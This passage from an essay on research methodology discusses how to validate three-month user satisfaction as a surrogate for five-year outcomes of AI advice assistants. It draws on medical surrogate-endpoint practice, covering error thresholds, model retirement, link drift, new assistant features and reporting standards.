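| Twenty comparisons do not fix the slope exactly | 0.026 |
| The new trial measures the early effect imprecisely | 0.02 |

The errors are independent, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.05² + 0.026² + 0.02²), or about 0.06. The 0.02 for the new trial applies if each group has 3,200 people and their answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 360 people in each group, the new trial's error would be 0.06 instead of 0.02, and the threshold would rise from 0.29 to about 0.40.

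More data would reduce the errors from the slope and the new trial, but not the 0.05, which reflects real differences between assistants. Even with no other error, the threshold would be 1.96 × 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.25. A gain of 0.2 would therefore be insufficient however many participants were added, and the company would need a surrogate that follows the long-term outcome more closely. If the assistants' early effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, this surrogate's true trial-level correlation is 0.85, which is not bad by medical standards.

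The example also assumes that an assistant with no early effect has no long-term effect on average. This is reasonable for comparisons between two assistants, since it is arbitrary which one counts as the treatment. It may be wrong for comparisons with no advice. If every assistant displaces conversations with friends, and this lowers the five-year outcome by 0.1 points, the forecast becomes 0.4 × effect − 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.54. The researchers should therefore fit a separate line for each kind of comparison, and they will need enough comparisons of each kind to do so.

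If each of the 20 comparisons has its own two groups, the study needs about 88,000 people who stay in it for five years. That is large, but smaller than SABRE's pool of participants, and giving someone an assistant is much cheaper than giving them a drug, though the human advisers would be the main expense.

### If the model retires before the study ends

The obvious objection is that these assistants will no longer matter in five years. OpenAI will have offered GPT-5.6 for 167 days, and at that pace about eleven generations of models would be released and retired before the first five-year results.

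A validation study tests a link between early and late effects, and that link can still hold after the models that provided the evidence are retired. Their retirement would defeat the study's purpose if it were meant to certify one model. SABRE's trials included several of alendronate, a drug from the 1990s, and the FDA now accepts bone density as evidence for drugs that have not yet been developed. Researchers can also continue follow-up without access to a retired model, since they only need to reach the people it advised.

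Each comparison has to start while both models are available, which was only 36 days for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. A standing study could recruit a sample of consenting users at every release and follow them for the full five years, even after a newer model has replaced both. If four companies each released models at GPT-5.6's pace and ran one comparison per release, they could start 20 comparisons in under two and a half years and have the last results within eight years.

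Until then, three-month satisfaction would be at best what the FDA calls a "reasonably likely" surrogate. The one-year and two-year results would show whether it was failing early.

A harder objection is that the link between the surrogate and the long-term outcome may change. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten early trials gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on tumour growth and effects on survival. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a later analysis of 22 trials found only 0.46. By then, patients whose tumours grew had more treatments to try next, so the first drug had less effect on how long they lived. Similarly, a clerk who gets advice in 2026 will probably have consulted several better assistants by 2031. Those later assistants may correct bad advice or repeat good advice to people who missed it the first time, and either would shrink the long-term difference between the original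 assistants.

The researchers can look for this by checking whether forecasts get worse as the gap grows between the models behind the line and the models they are predicting. They should also state in advance when the validation lapses. The FDA updates its list of accepted surrogates every six months and, according to FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, stops accepting a surrogate for a use if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit. But Regulatory Focus reports that nobody outside the agency knows its requirements for adding or removing one. For advice, the published rules might say that validation lapses when:

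- three of the last ten long-term results fall outside their 95% intervals, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the intervals were sound
- a company trains an assistant to raise the surrogate, since the old link may not survive that
- a new assistant's early effect is larger than any in the earlier comparisons
- two years pass without a new five-year result

The limits of three in ten and two years are judgement calls, but it is better to make them before anyone knows which assistant they would favour.

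### Do new kinds of advice break the link?

For years, fluoride's failure reduced confidence in bone density as a surrogate. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride changes the mineral itself, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone.

Vilaca and colleagues checked whether the link depends on how a drug works. Most of their trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. In those trials, the R² for fractures other than those visible only on an X-ray was 0.65 and the threshold was 2.07%. Adding two trials of drugs that work differently changed these figures to 0.71 and 2.04%, and both trials fell on the line. This is reassuring about those two drugs, but two trials can't show that every future drug will behave the same way.

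Even a surrogate with an excellent record may not be valid for a new treatment. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 trials of blood-pressure drugs, with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes and heart failure. But they want more evidence before anyone applies this result to renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves near the kidneys. The FDA's list of surrogates records the mechanism of the drugs that have used each one, and describes blood pressure as "mechanism agnostic" because many kinds of drugs have used it.

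AI advice has no equivalent list, but it is possible to say which changes would make an old link doubtful.

| New feature | Why three-month satisfaction might mean something different |
|---|---|
| The assistant applies for jobs on the clerk's behalf | The clerk has a job but never learned how to look for one |
| It remembers years of conversations | Satisfaction partly reflects familiarity |
| It checks in every day | The effect may last only as long as the messages do |
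| It recommends a sponsor's training courses | The clerk likes the course and finds out later that employers don't |

A new model that differs from the old ones only in making fewer mistakes can probably be grouped with them. One with any of these features should count as a new kind of treatment until a few comparisons have shown where it falls relative to the line. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* gives the formal reason. The calculation treats past trials as a random sample from a population of trials, and its conclusions apply only to future trials from the same population. For AI advice, nobody can say exactly which trials belong to that population, so researchers will have to argue about it case by case, as the FDA does with drugs.

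### What to report when no surrogate qualifies

For some years, no surrogate for AI advice will qualify, and companies will publish early results anyway. Medicine has reporting rules that suit this situation. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers the plan for a trial, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers the finished report. Manyara and colleagues developed the latter with a survey of specialists and patients from 30 countries. Its 11 items require researchers, among other things, to:

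- state in the summary that the main measure is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces
- give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment and these people, or admit that there is none
- say whether the trial was large enough to detect an effect that would predict a real benefit
- discuss whether the trial was big and long enough to reveal harms
- describe any plans to check the result against the real outcome
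- state whether participants knew before joining that the trial would rely on a surrogate

The rules concern honesty, so a trial can follow all of them and still use a worthless surrogate. They would still be an improvement, because of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 that relied on a surrogate, only 37 discussed whether it was valid. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial that had clearly told participants about the surrogate, so they adapted an example.

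IQWiG allows its reports to present results for an unvalidated surrogate, but it never accepts those results as proof of a benefit, however large they are.

In the worked example, a company with the validated surrogate could report that users of the new assistant were 0.2 points more satisfied at three months, and that earlier comparisons predict a change of between −0.04 and 0.20 points at five years, so a long-term benefit remains unproven. Without a validated surrogate, it would have no basis for the five-year range and would have to leave it out. It could still report the 0.2 points with its confidence interval, the harms so far, how many people stopped replying, and when the five-year results are due.
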